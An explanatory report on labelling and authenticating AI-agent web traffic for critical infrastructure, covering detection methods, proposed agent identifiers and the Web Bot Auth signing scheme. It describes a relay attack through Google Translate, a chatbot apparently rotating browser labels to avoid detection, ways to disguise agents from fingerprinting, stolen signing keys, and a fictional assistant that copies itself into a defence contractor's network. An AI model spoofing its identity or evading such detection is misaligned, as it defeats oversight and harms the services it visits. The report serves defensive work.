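# Agent identifiers for critical infrastructure: labelling and authenticating traffic from AI agents

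## Why defenders cannot reliably tell AI agents from other traffic

An agent identifier is a lasting credential that an AI agent sends with its requests so that the receiving system can tell that they come from an agent and which organisation is responsible for it. Most agents in use today have no such identifier. A hospital's patient portal or a bank's payment service receives requests from people, search engines, price scrapers, password-guessing scripts and, increasingly, AI agents, and these requests look much alike. Security staff who want to treat them differently have to infer where each came from, largely from labels that the senders write themselves.

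### Agents, requests and keys

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes an instruction, observes the state of a web page or program, reasons about the next step, picks an action, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result in the next round. An agent asked to move a medical appointment might open the clinic's site, read the calendar, click a free slot and fill in the form. An older kind of bot instead runs a routine that a programmer fixed beforehand. Some agents run on a provider's cloud machines. Others run on the user's own computer, either as a browser extension or as a browser with the agent built in (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026, *FP-Agent*).

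Any agent that uses the web does so by sending web requests, which are short messages from a client (a browser, a script, an agent) to a server. The first line of a request gives a method and a path, for instance GET and the address of an appointments page. The next lines are headers, each of which pairs a name with a value. One header names the site, another describes the client's software, and others may carry login details. A request that submits a form also has a body. The client writes all of this. The only thing it cannot simply make up is its IP address, the numeric network address from which it connects, because the server's replies have to reach that address.

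A key pair lets the sender of such a message make a claim that the other side can check. The pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a digital signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail. Publishing the public key is safe because deriving the private key from it is impractical. Unlike with a password, the party doing the checking holds no secret worth stealing.

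Critical infrastructure means the organisations and systems whose disruption would interrupt services a society depends on. Countries differ on which sectors they count. Sam Thornton, chief operating officer of Bridewell, gives energy, water, transport and healthcare as examples in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also discuss finance and government services. They expect healthcare and finance to adopt AI agents sooner than sectors that rely on physical processes and old control systems.

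### The labels servers have relied on

The oldest label is the User-Agent string, a header that identifies the client. OpenAI, for example, documents three names for its own bots: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. The string is free text, so anyone can write "GPTBot" into it, and a bot's operator can write "Chrome" instead. Honest developers may also need the header for two purposes that it cannot serve well at once. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, note that developers may want an agent driving the Chromium browser to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while still wanting sites to know that it is an agent.

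*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI companies' fetchers label themselves. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every distinct visitor its own version of the details. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. In March and April 2026 they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", the researchers knew which visitor had supplied the page. They found evidence of which visitors supplied 18 of the chatbots, and six of those chatbots repeated content from visitors whose User-Agent string was that of an ordinary browser. Answers from Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, matched visitors under eight different browser and app names. The researchers infer that Kimi rotates its label, possibly to avoid detection.

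The test ran from a single university network. It traced each page to a visitor but couldn't show who ran that visitor, so a contractor may have done some of the fetching. It also tested chatbots looking things up, which is a simpler task than an agent filling in forms. Still, a third of the chatbots is a large share for a labelling system that depends on voluntary compliance.

IP addresses are harder to fake. An operator (the organisation that runs a bot or agent and answers for its traffic) publishes the addresses its machines use, and a server checks each visitor's address against the list. According to *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026), Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Amazon publish such lists. A scraper that claims to be Google's crawler but runs on a home connection fails the check because its address is not on Google's list.

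A published list of IP addresses is weak evidence of who is sending traffic when an agent's operator rents its machines. The cloud company that owns the addresses publishes them as its own, many tenants use them, and the agent's operator then publishes some of them again. Meunier and Major observe that little ties this second list to the business sending the requests. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but that takes money, time and specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. There is no useful list for an agent running on somebody's laptop, because its traffic leaves from the same home connection as the user's own browsing.

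A related check uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The server looks up the hostname registered for the visitor's IP address, which for Google's main crawler should end in a Google domain such as googlebot.com. The server then looks up that hostname and confirms that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because anyone can attach a misleading name to an address they control, but only Google can make a Google name point to that address. Rijo traces the method to a September 2006 post by Google's Matt Cutts, and Google still recommends it. It suits a company with its own network. A small agent company that rents machines will often have hostnames belonging to its hosting provider, so the lookup confirms only the provider.

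An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs call directly. A shared API key is a secret string that the service issues to a client and checks with each request. This works tolerably well between a hospital and its insurer, but an agent visiting a site for the first time has no key for it. A thousand agent operators dealing with ten thousand sites would also need ten million secrets, each stored in two places and replaced from time to time. Reusing one secret everywhere would be worse, because every site that received it could then pose as the agent. With key pairs, the same thousand operators would publish a thousand public keys.

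### A relay through Google Translate

A server that accepts a known bot's name only when the request comes from that bot's known addresses does better than one that trusts the name or the address alone. *Are You Ready for AI Shopping Bots?* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an attack that passes this check. Kaplan leads threat intelligence at Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots.

Suppose an attacker wants to copy pages from a shop that blocks scrapers. The attacker submits a page's URL to Google Translate. Google's servers fetch the page to translate it, so the request reaches the shop from a Google IP address. The attacker also supplies a User-Agent string that imitates one of Google's automated services, and Google Translate forwards it almost unchanged. The shop lets the request in because both the User-Agent and the IP address point to Google. A reverse DNS lookup would be unlikely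 to help, since the machine belongs to Google.

Both labels correctly identify the machine but misidentify who is using it. Kaplan gives no count of requests or affected shops, and the account comes from a vendor with a product to sell, so it supports the claim that the trick works but is weak evidence of how common it is. Cequence reported the flaw to Google. The relay here only fetched pages, but Kaplan worries that agents will be relays that also log in, order and pay, which would make their misuse more serious.

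### Recognising agents by behaviour

Cequence's researchers did find subtle differences between the relayed requests and genuine ones. Fingerprinting, which means recognising software from the way it connects and behaves, is the main alternative to labels, and it works very well on current agents in the laboratory. Kang and colleagues sent six agents to a site they controlled, along with human visitors and conventional crawlers, and recorded the timing of requests, the set-up of the encrypted connection, the headers, and mouse and keyboard activity. A simple classifier told the groups apart with 100% accuracy.

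Wang and colleagues ran seven browsing agents about a thousand times each on a mock site for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and compared them with 56 students. They scored their classifiers by F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are neither. The classifiers scored about 0.82 using only browser features, such as fonts and screen size, and more than 0.99 using typing, scrolling and mouse movement.

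The signs that reveal an AI agent are quite specific. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, holds each key for about 53 milliseconds and waits barely one millisecond before pressing the next. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserts the start of a long text programmatically and types only the last 20 characters.

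Agents can therefore sometimes be told from people, but the laboratory conditions made detection easier. In both experiments the agents ran more or less as their developers had shipped them, and nobody tried to disguise them. The traits that gave them away are also accidents of current code. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude switched to keystrokes. A determined attacker could add human-looking pauses.

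Detecting agents by their behaviour also takes time. After three requests, the classifier of Kang and colleagues had only just passed an F1 of 0.6, and an attempt to log in with a stolen password may need no more requests than that. API requests involve no mouse movement or scrolling to observe. A fingerprint also identifies only the product, not who is running it. Anybody can download Skyvern, so a hospital that recognises Skyvern's traffic still does not know whom to contact.

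Deployed defences have lagged behind those tested in the laboratory. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents in the same study by Wang and colleagues, published in May 2026. It has since launched Precursor, which monitors behaviour throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that, in early data from Precursor, sessions often pass from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper browses and then hands over the checkout. A single check at the start of a visit will miss these changes.

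### How much traffic is automated

Estimates of the automated share of traffic differ by a factor of two. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts it above half, and Rijo gave 57.4% in October 2026 for HTML traffic, meaning requests for web pages. Cloudflare's page measure counts every kind of bot but leaves out streaming, gaming, email and app use, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. Thales, a security company, classed 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated and 40% as malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports a figure of 26.5% for the year to June 2026 from DataDome, which sells bot detection and analysed trillions of requests to more than 75,000 customer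 sites. Each company counts its own customers' visitors by its own rules, and all three earn money from the problem. The figures support only a wide range, from about a quarter to well over half of a website's traffic, depending on the site and on what one counts.

AI agents are a small part of this traffic. AI bots of all kinds averaged 4.2% of page requests in Cloudflare's data for 2025, and Kaplan found that most self-identified AI traffic to retailers came from crawlers gathering training data. But AI traffic is growing quickly. DataDome recorded an 82.3% rise in traffic from agents and AI crawlers over the year it covered, against 13.2% for people, and monthly AI requests to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. These counts include only AI clients that identify themselves or that a detector recognises, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

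Good figures for impersonation of known bots are harder to find. DataDome reports that malicious software copies the User-Agent strings of recognised AI services, but doesn't say how often. Thales found that more than 10% of sessions by AI fetchers, which retrieve pages to answer a user's question, set off rules meant for bad bots. This figure doesn't measure impersonation, because genuine fetchers can also set off those rules, and many of the resulting blocks reflect a customer's decision to keep certain AI tools out. Seiden and colleagues looked for fakes among visits that were labelled as Google's or Brave's search crawlers and whose content later appeared in chatbot answers, and found none.

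Any such rate can miss impostors, because researchers can count only those that a second check exposes. They would count an impostor's request relayed through Google Translate as genuine.

DataDome also sent ten kinds of simulated bot to 21,491 popular websites to test how they respond. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through and only 2.4% stopped or challenged every bot. Some of the sites may not mind bots on their public pages, and popular websites are a poor guide to banks or water companies. Still, the results suggest that sites usually don't check for bots at all, whereas the research literature describes detectors competing with bots that disguise themselves.

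### Why this matters for security now

AI agents now carry out intrusions. In a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, they did 80–90% of the work against about thirty organisations, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, links the rise to freely available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models. The FBI had also warned that attackers were using AI tools built for security testing, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC also says the attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, such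 as guessable passwords and systems left exposed to the internet. Telling agents apart from other visitors would not fix these weaknesses, but it might help defenders notice sooner that an agent is trying to exploit them, as such attempts become faster and cheaper.

In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed that organisations running critical infrastructure begin requiring a lasting, ideally cryptographically verifiable identifier from every outside agent that deals with them. The identifiers would chiefly provide records of agent activity, which defenders would combine with other evidence to detect and investigate attacks. They would start with critical infrastructure because attacks there do the most damage and regulators already have authority over many of the sectors. They do not present identifiers as a way to keep attackers out, and they accept that agents running on an attacker's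 own models will mostly carry none.

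## What an agent identifier identifies

Researchers had been discussing agent identifiers for about two years before Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed them for critical infrastructure. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, led much of that work, which mainly aimed to hold people accountable for what their agents do. Using identifiers to detect attacks changes which agents need them and what they should identify.

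### From accountability to detection

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines an agent identifier as an indication of whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. At its simplest, it could signal only that some agent took part. The paper proposes identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs, to help governments and the public learn who uses AI agents, where, why and how. Identifiers would be used to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, compile statistics on agents in high-risk settings, and trace harm. For example, if people complained about an agent running financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to an "agent card", a record describing the system, the particular copy and the people behind it. The regulator could then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or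 shut it down.

By June of that year the focus had narrowed to individual copies of a system. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. Their ID consists of an identifier, a unique string referring to one instance, and attributes, which can be any information about that instance, such as past incidents. They identify instances because copies of the same system can behave differently, for example if one has a malicious user or an attacker has hijacked it. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent starts sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police trace the sub-agents' IDs to the user. They concede that the police could perhaps have done this with IP addresses, but more slowly.

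*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the agent ID from two things it might carry. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as number plates and a registry link a car to a driver. Certification vouches for claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. Keeping these separate would let a hospital recognise a returning agent without learning its owner's name. A trusted intermediary would hold the name and release it only when needed, for instance for legal action.

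The 2025 paper lists detecting an agent that harms several services as one use of an ID, but accountability remained the usual reason for wanting one. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still justified agent identity by investigators' need to determine which system caused a harm and on whose authority it acted. It judged the technical frameworks too new to say whether they would work at scale.

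Mittelsteadt and colleagues put detection first and want identifiers mainly for the telemetry (activity records) they would give defenders. Coverage matters much more for detection than for investigating a single fraud, which needs only one identifier that leads to the right person. To spot unusual behaviour, defenders need identifiers on a good share of all agent traffic, most of it harmless, so that they have a normal pattern to compare against.

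The recommendations differ accordingly. In June 2024 Chan and colleagues advised only limited experiments and thought services should still admit agents without IDs, although they said critical infrastructure might justify attaching the user's identity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues go much further and propose a requirement, but they expect imperfect compliance and think the scheme would be useful even if only a plurality of agents carried identifiers.

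### The three required elements

Mittelsteadt and colleagues leave the technical format open, but they require three elements: a persistent identifier for each agent instance, structured metadata describing the agent, and a registry. In their invented example, a hospital called Tokenridge General has an agent that submits claims to an insurer called LLMutual. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token containing the identifier Agent85CTQ. The agent keeps the same identifier from month to month and would also present it to other insurers. Ideally, recipients can check the identifier cryptographically.

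The metadata comes in three kinds:

- Accountability metadata names the people and organisations responsible for the agent. Here it gives Tokenridge General as the authorising organisation.
- Delegation metadata records how authority passed to the agent. Here it came from Angela Smith, a member of the hospital's staff. If Agent85CTQ started a helper, the helper's own record would name Agent85CTQ as its parent.
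- Behaviour metadata describes what to expect of the agent. Here it lists the model, OpenModel-7B, and one permitted action, submitting claims.

The registry is the authoritative record of which identifiers exist and which are still valid. LLMutual checks it to confirm that the provider issued Agent85CTQ and has not revoked it. Without a registry, the insurer could read the metadata but would have little reason to believe it.

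Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that an identifier, basic information about where the agent comes from, and an active-or-revoked status would alone support much of the detection they have in mind. That helps, because current schemes are better at verifying who issued or operates an agent than its permissions or its place in a delegation chain.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme in Meunier and Major's draft standard, shows which organisation an agent represents but does not distinguish between that organisation's agents.

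### Five things an identifier can name

"Which agent is this?" can have several correct answers. Suppose Acme sells an agent, ClaimsBot. A billing firm runs forty copies of it for various clinics, and copy 17 is filing a claim with an insurer for one clinic. An identifier could identify any of the following, each useful to the insurer's security team in a different way.

| Level | In the example | What the insurer could do with the name |
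|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Acme | Report a flaw to the company that can fix it |
| Product | ClaimsBot | Look up known weaknesses |
| Operator | The billing firm | Call someone who can stop the agent |
| Instance | Copy 17 | Block one copy and leave the other 39 working |
| Principal | The clinic | Ask whether it wanted this claim filed |

One organisation often fills several of these roles. A company that builds an agent and runs it on its own servers is both vendor and operator. With open-source agents such as Skyvern, a different party can fill each role.

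Existing proposals assign identifiers at different levels. The Signed Agent Identity Protocol, or *SAIP* (Jovancevic, 2026), is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many internet standards. Its April 2026 version expired in October. *SAIP* recommends identifiers of the form vendor.type.instance, so copy 17 might be acme.claimsbot.17. A server could then set rules for everything from Acme, for all ClaimsBots, or for that one copy. The format has no separate place for the operator. Jovancevic defines the vendor as the organisation responsible for the agent, which works if Acme runs its own software. In the example, the billing firm runs it, so either the name points to Acme, which isn't running the agent, or the billing firm has to register as the vendor of a product it did not make.

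*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) instead separates the model, the configured agent (a model with its instructions and tools), the workload (a process running on some machine) and the authority that someone has delegated to the agent. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once. Companies already have mature ways of giving each workload its own short-lived credential. According to the paper, such a credential proves that a trusted process is connecting, but not what that process will do next.

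The word "instance" is also ambiguous. In June 2024, Chan and colleagues used it to mean one user together with one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session, which might last ten minutes. Jovancevic uses it to mean an installation, which might run for years. The persistence that Mittelsteadt and colleagues require fits an installation much better, because an agent that received a new identifier for every conversation would never build up a record for a defender to compare with its present behaviour.

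In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that the law could reward or punish the AIs themselves. They consider thick identity essential for governing AIs, but very hard to achieve. A defender can mostly do without thick identity. To block a copy of an agent and call its operator, a hospital has to know which copy and which operator are involved, but not the agent's goals. It would struggle to determine those goals anyway because, as Arbel and colleagues note, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

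### Credentials that do a different job

Several familiar credentials overlap with agent identifiers. A session token is a temporary string that a service issues, usually at login, to recognise later requests from the same visit. Other services do not recognise it. Chan and colleagues describe a similar limit on access tokens, which services issue when a user lets an app into an account. Such a token cannot link an agent's activity at a bank with its activity at a hospital, or a sub-agent with the agent that started it.

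A service account is a login that a platform provides for software instead of a person. It can last for years, but it works only within that platform. Several programs may also share one, in which case the logs record the account but not which program used it. Such sharing seems to be common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

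Watermarks are hidden patterns in text, images or audio that show that an AI produced them. In January 2024, Chan and colleagues counted watermarks as one possible form of agent identifier, suited to images. By June they had separated the two, reasoning that a watermark is not meant to describe a particular AI system. Watermarks also can't label infrastructure requests that contain no images or prose, such as a request for a patient's insurance history.

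Proof of personhood shows that a unique human is behind an account without revealing who that person is. A visitor without such proof could be an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person who never obtained the credential, so the absence of proof does not establish who or what the visitor is.

### Identifying, authenticating and authorising

A server has to distinguish three steps that discussions of agent identity often conflate. Identifying means stating a name, as when the hospital's agent says it is Agent85CTQ. Authenticating means checking that statement, which the insurer does by verifying the signature and consulting the registry. Authorising means deciding what the named party may do. For example, the insurer might let Agent85CTQ submit claims but not see a patient's past records.

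Jovancevic forbids the use of SAIP for authorisation. The hospital example separates identification from authorisation less clearly, because the token lists "submitting claims" as a permitted action and the insurer clears the agent to proceed once it has checked the token. That list is best read as the hospital's statement of what its agent should be doing, and the insurer may want to allow less. An agent can also pass every check and still do harm. For example, a malicious instruction on a web page can hijack an agent without changing its name or key.

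An agent may also give a name that fails the check. Jovancevic would have servers trust such an agent less than one that gives no name, because false names corrupt the records everyone else relies on. This makes sense for forgeries, but SAIP also treats an expired key record as a failed check, so an honest clinic that forgot to renew its record would rank below an anonymous attacker. A defender would do better to log the reason for each failure than to give every failure the same low rank.

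### A thousand copies of one agent

The various definitions give the same result for a single agent that runs on one machine for one operator, but different results once someone copies, splits or alters the agent, all of which are easy to do with software.

If an operator runs a thousand copies of a claims agent, Web Bot Auth would show an insurer one organisation. Under SAIP, the copies would share a vendor and a type but count as a thousand instances. Under the June 2024 definition, there could be several thousand instances, because one copy can serve many users and each user's session counts separately. Arbel and colleagues would look for groups of copies with shared beliefs and goals, which they admit is very difficult when an agent has multiplied into a swarm.

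The insurer needs an identifier that names both the operator and the instance. Suppose each of the operator's 1,000 copies tries 20 passwords on the insurer's login page, and the insurer has set an alarm for any agent that makes more than 50 attempts. If the insurer counts only by instance, the alarm won't go off, even though the copies have made 20,000 attempts between them. Now suppose an attacker has hijacked one copy while the other 999 are filing honest claims. If the insurer can see only the operator, it has to block all the copies or none.

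Counting instances depends on the operator's cooperation, though. Software can be copied exactly, including its keys, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce one identity per copy without tying each identity to hardware. A careless or dishonest operator could run a thousand copies, all identified as Agent85CTQ.

### Sub-agents on another company's model

An agent may also hand part of its work to helpers that run on a different company's model. If the operator only calls the second model through an API and itself sends all the requests to the insurer, the insurer still sees the same operator and key, and the metadata can list both models.

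Identification gets harder when the second company hosts the helpers and they contact the insurer directly. If that company signs their requests, Web Bot Auth would show its name but not the operator that started the job. Chan and colleagues' June 2024 scheme would give each helper its own ID with a link to its parent's, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues' delegation metadata serves the same purpose. The helpers then count as separate agents within one family. Arbel and colleagues' standard might treat a parent and its helpers as one agent if they pursue the same goals.

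Linked identifiers are the most useful of these to a defender. They would show that five visitors from three companies belong to one operation, and they would let the insurer stop one helper or the whole operation. But the link exists only if the second company records it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn to a company that issues no IDs, or run the helpers themselves. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain with several hand-overs.

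Arbel and colleagues tell a fictional story about what happens without parent links between agents. A household lets its AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model and a group of small open-source agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, the small agents no longer exist and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Identifiers with parent links, kept in the logs of the services involved, would at least have given the investigators somewhere to start.

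### A model replaced in the middle of a task

Suppose the billing firm upgrades the model behind copy 17 while the copy is halfway through a long claim. Under SAIP the identifier stays the same, because it names the installation. In the June 2024 scheme the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The new model requires a new system part, but the user and the interaction history, which define the instance, continue. Arbel and colleagues treat this as a case of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. They think appeals to psychological continuity do not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

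In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) take the strictest view. They tie an agent's identity to a hash of its model, a short value computed from the model's data that changes if the data does. They would also check over time whether the agent behaves as its declared model should. A secretly swapped model then shows up as a mismatch and possible tampering. They worry that an operator could earn a good reputation with a well-behaved model and then quietly substitute a malicious one.

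That is a real risk, but making the model part of the agent's identity is an awkward remedy. If every new model meant a new agent, defenders could no longer link an agent to its past record after a routine upgrade, and an agent with a bad record could escape it by switching models. Keeping the identifier stable, listing the model in the metadata, and recording the time of each change would serve defenders better. An analyst who sees copy 17 start requesting unusual files at 14:05 could also see that its model changed at 14:04. This relies on the operator to report changes truthfully. Checking such a report from outside requires attestation, which is evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what a remote system is running.

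### A key moved to a different program

A valid signature does not show which program used the private key. If someone takes the key from a claims agent and gives it to a program that harvests patient records, a server that checks only the signature will mistake the harvester for the claims agent. Chan and colleagues use the term "instance spoofing" for cases where an attacker attaches a genuine ID to their own instance.

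Some schemes make the move harder. Jovancevic recommends keeping the master key in security hardware, which makes it difficult to move to another machine, although a different program on the same machine might still be able to use it. Services that issue workload credentials examine a process before giving it one, so a program running in the wrong place should not get a credential, but a program that someone has altered inside an approved container might. The behavioural check that Ramil and colleagues propose could catch the harvester if it behaves differently enough from the agent it replaced.

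Some such moves are legitimate, as when the billing firm rewrites its agent from scratch and keeps the old key. For accountability, it is then correct to treat the new program as the same agent, because the same firm answers for it. Even after a theft, the key's owner is the right party to contact, though not the one to blame. But the information about behaviour no longer holds, because the declared permissions and the record of normal activity describe a program that is no longer running. The insurer can safely conclude only that someone with access to the billing firm's key sent the request, so it has to keep watching what the sender does.

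## How an agent signs a request and a server checks it

OpenAI, Google and several other companies now sign their agents' requests using a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and signs requests with the matching private key. Any server that receives a signed request can fetch the public key and check the signature. The two sides do not have to arrange anything beforehand, so an insurer could check a request from a hospital's agent the first time the agent visits its site.

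The scheme builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web messages that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. The standard leaves open which parts of a message to sign and where to find the keys. Meunier and Major's draft specifies both for automated clients. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it can still change, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

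### Publishing the key

The operator first makes a key pair and puts the public key in a file called a key directory. It serves this file from its own website at the path the draft reserves for it, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Because the path is always the same, a server needs only the operator's domain to find its keys. The operator has to use HTTPS (encrypted web traffic) so that the server can verify which website the file came from.

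Each directory entry holds a public key and details about it, which can include the dates between which the key is valid. This period is 30 days in the draft's sample directory. The entry also has a label called a thumbprint, which is a hash of the key. In practice, two different keys never have the same thumbprint, and a server can recompute the thumbprint from the key to check that the label is correct.

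Meunier and Major recommend that the directory's server also sign its response with every key on the list. This shows that whoever compiled the list holds the private keys and did not just copy someone else's public keys.

An operator can instead point servers to a key file at some other path. This is more flexible but gives the server less information, because HTTPS confirms which website served the file, not who controls the path. On a site where thousands of customers have their own pages, any of them might be able to post a key file, whereas the reserved path is controlled by whoever runs the domain.

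### Choosing what to sign

A signature covers only the parts of the request that the agent's software selects. The draft requires these to include the name of the site that the request is for and the address of the agent's keys. If the signature covers only those two parts, anyone who copies it can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires. The agent can limit this reuse by also signing the method, the path or individual items in the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark).

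None of these options covers the body of the request, which contains the data from a submitted form. To protect the body, the agent must add a Content-Digest header, which holds a hash of the body, and sign that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold each body in memory before sending it. That is reasonable for a search crawler, but a bank should ask for the signed hash, since the body of a payment form contains the amount and the payee. The bank can do this because the draft lets a server reject a request and list what the agent needs to sign.

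Every signature also comes with four parameters:

- `created` is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970.
- `expires` is the time after which servers should reject the signature. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.
- `keyid` is the thumbprint of the key, which tells the server which entry in the directory to use.
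- `tag` is always the text `web-bot-auth`, so that servers can ignore signatures made for other purposes.

### One signed request

Suppose Tokenridge General, the invented hospital from Mittelsteadt and colleagues' example, publishes its keys at agents.tokenridge.example. At 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, its agent opens the status page of a claim on the insurer's website by sending the request below. The thumbprint and signature are shortened, and the long header would normally be a single line.

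```
GET /claims/4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: portal.llmutual.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.tokenridge.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796115600;
    expires=1796115660;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zm9y...==:
```

Web Bot Auth adds the last three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the keys. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, followed by the four parameters. In this example, the signature expires 60 seconds after the agent made it. `Signature` holds the signature. The label `sig1` links the three entries.

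To produce the signature, the agent's software first writes out the selected parts, one to a line, and finishes with a line that repeats the list and the parameters:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": portal.llmutual.example
"@path": /claims/4471
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.tokenridge.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796115600;
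    expires=1796115660;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The agent signs this exact text but never sends it, because the insurer's server can rebuild it from the request. The last line contains the terms of the signature, so anyone who extended the expiry time or dropped the path from the list would change the text, and the signature would no longer match.

A common algorithm for computing the signature is Ed25519. It uses points on a curve, which can be added to one another, and a fixed, public starting point *B*. The private key is a large number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, which is *B* added to itself *a* times. To sign a text *M*, the software takes a fresh secret number *r* and computes the point *R* = *rB*. It hashes *R*, *A* and *M* together into a number *h*, then computes *S* = *r* + *ha*, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime.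 The signature consists of *R* and *S*.

The server has *A*, *B*, *R*, *S* and the text, so it can compute *h* itself and check whether *SB* = *R* + *hA*. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because *SB* is *rB* + *haB*. If even one character of the text has changed, *h* changes too and the equation fails. Producing a new *S* that fits the changed text requires the private number *a*.

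The signed text does not include the User-Agent header or the IP address. The agent can therefore still describe itself as Chromium, and the hospital can run it on rented machines without publishing a list of their addresses.

### How the server checks it

The check can run on the insurer's own server or at a company that filters its traffic. It has four steps:

1. Read the three headers and confirm that the tag is `web-bot-auth`.
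2. Look in the cache for the key with this thumbprint at this address. If it is not there, fetch the hospital's key directory.
3. Rebuild the signed text from the request as it arrived.
4. Check the signature against that text, and check the current time against `created` and `expires`.

Fetching the directory carries some risk because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the insurer's network, or of a file that never ends. Meunier and Major advise servers to refuse private network addresses and to limit the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time. They also forbid servers to follow redirects automatically.

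The directory comes with a caching time, which is one day in the draft's sample. Until that time runs out, a server can check further requests against its own copy instead of fetching the directory again. The server can also cache a failed fetch for up to five minutes, so that it doesn't retry every time the agent sends a request.

The check has three possible outcomes. In the example, the insurer's server fetches the directory, finds the key, and confirms that the equation holds and the minute has not run out. The request is then *verified*, and the server can log it under the hospital's address.

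If somebody copies the three headers onto a request for /claims/9999, the server rebuilds the text with the new path, the equation fails, and the request is *invalid*. The original request would also be invalid if it arrived at 9:05. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) describes a request that fails the check as coming from an impostor or as malformed. An honest, well-formed request can also fail, for example if a proxy between the hospital and the insurer rewrites the path, because the server then rebuilds a different text from the one the agent signed.

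The third outcome is *unverified*, meaning the server lacks the information to decide. The hospital's directory may be offline with nothing in the cache, or it may list no key with that thumbprint. Meunier and Major recommend treating this outcome as one signal among others, not as a pass or a failure.

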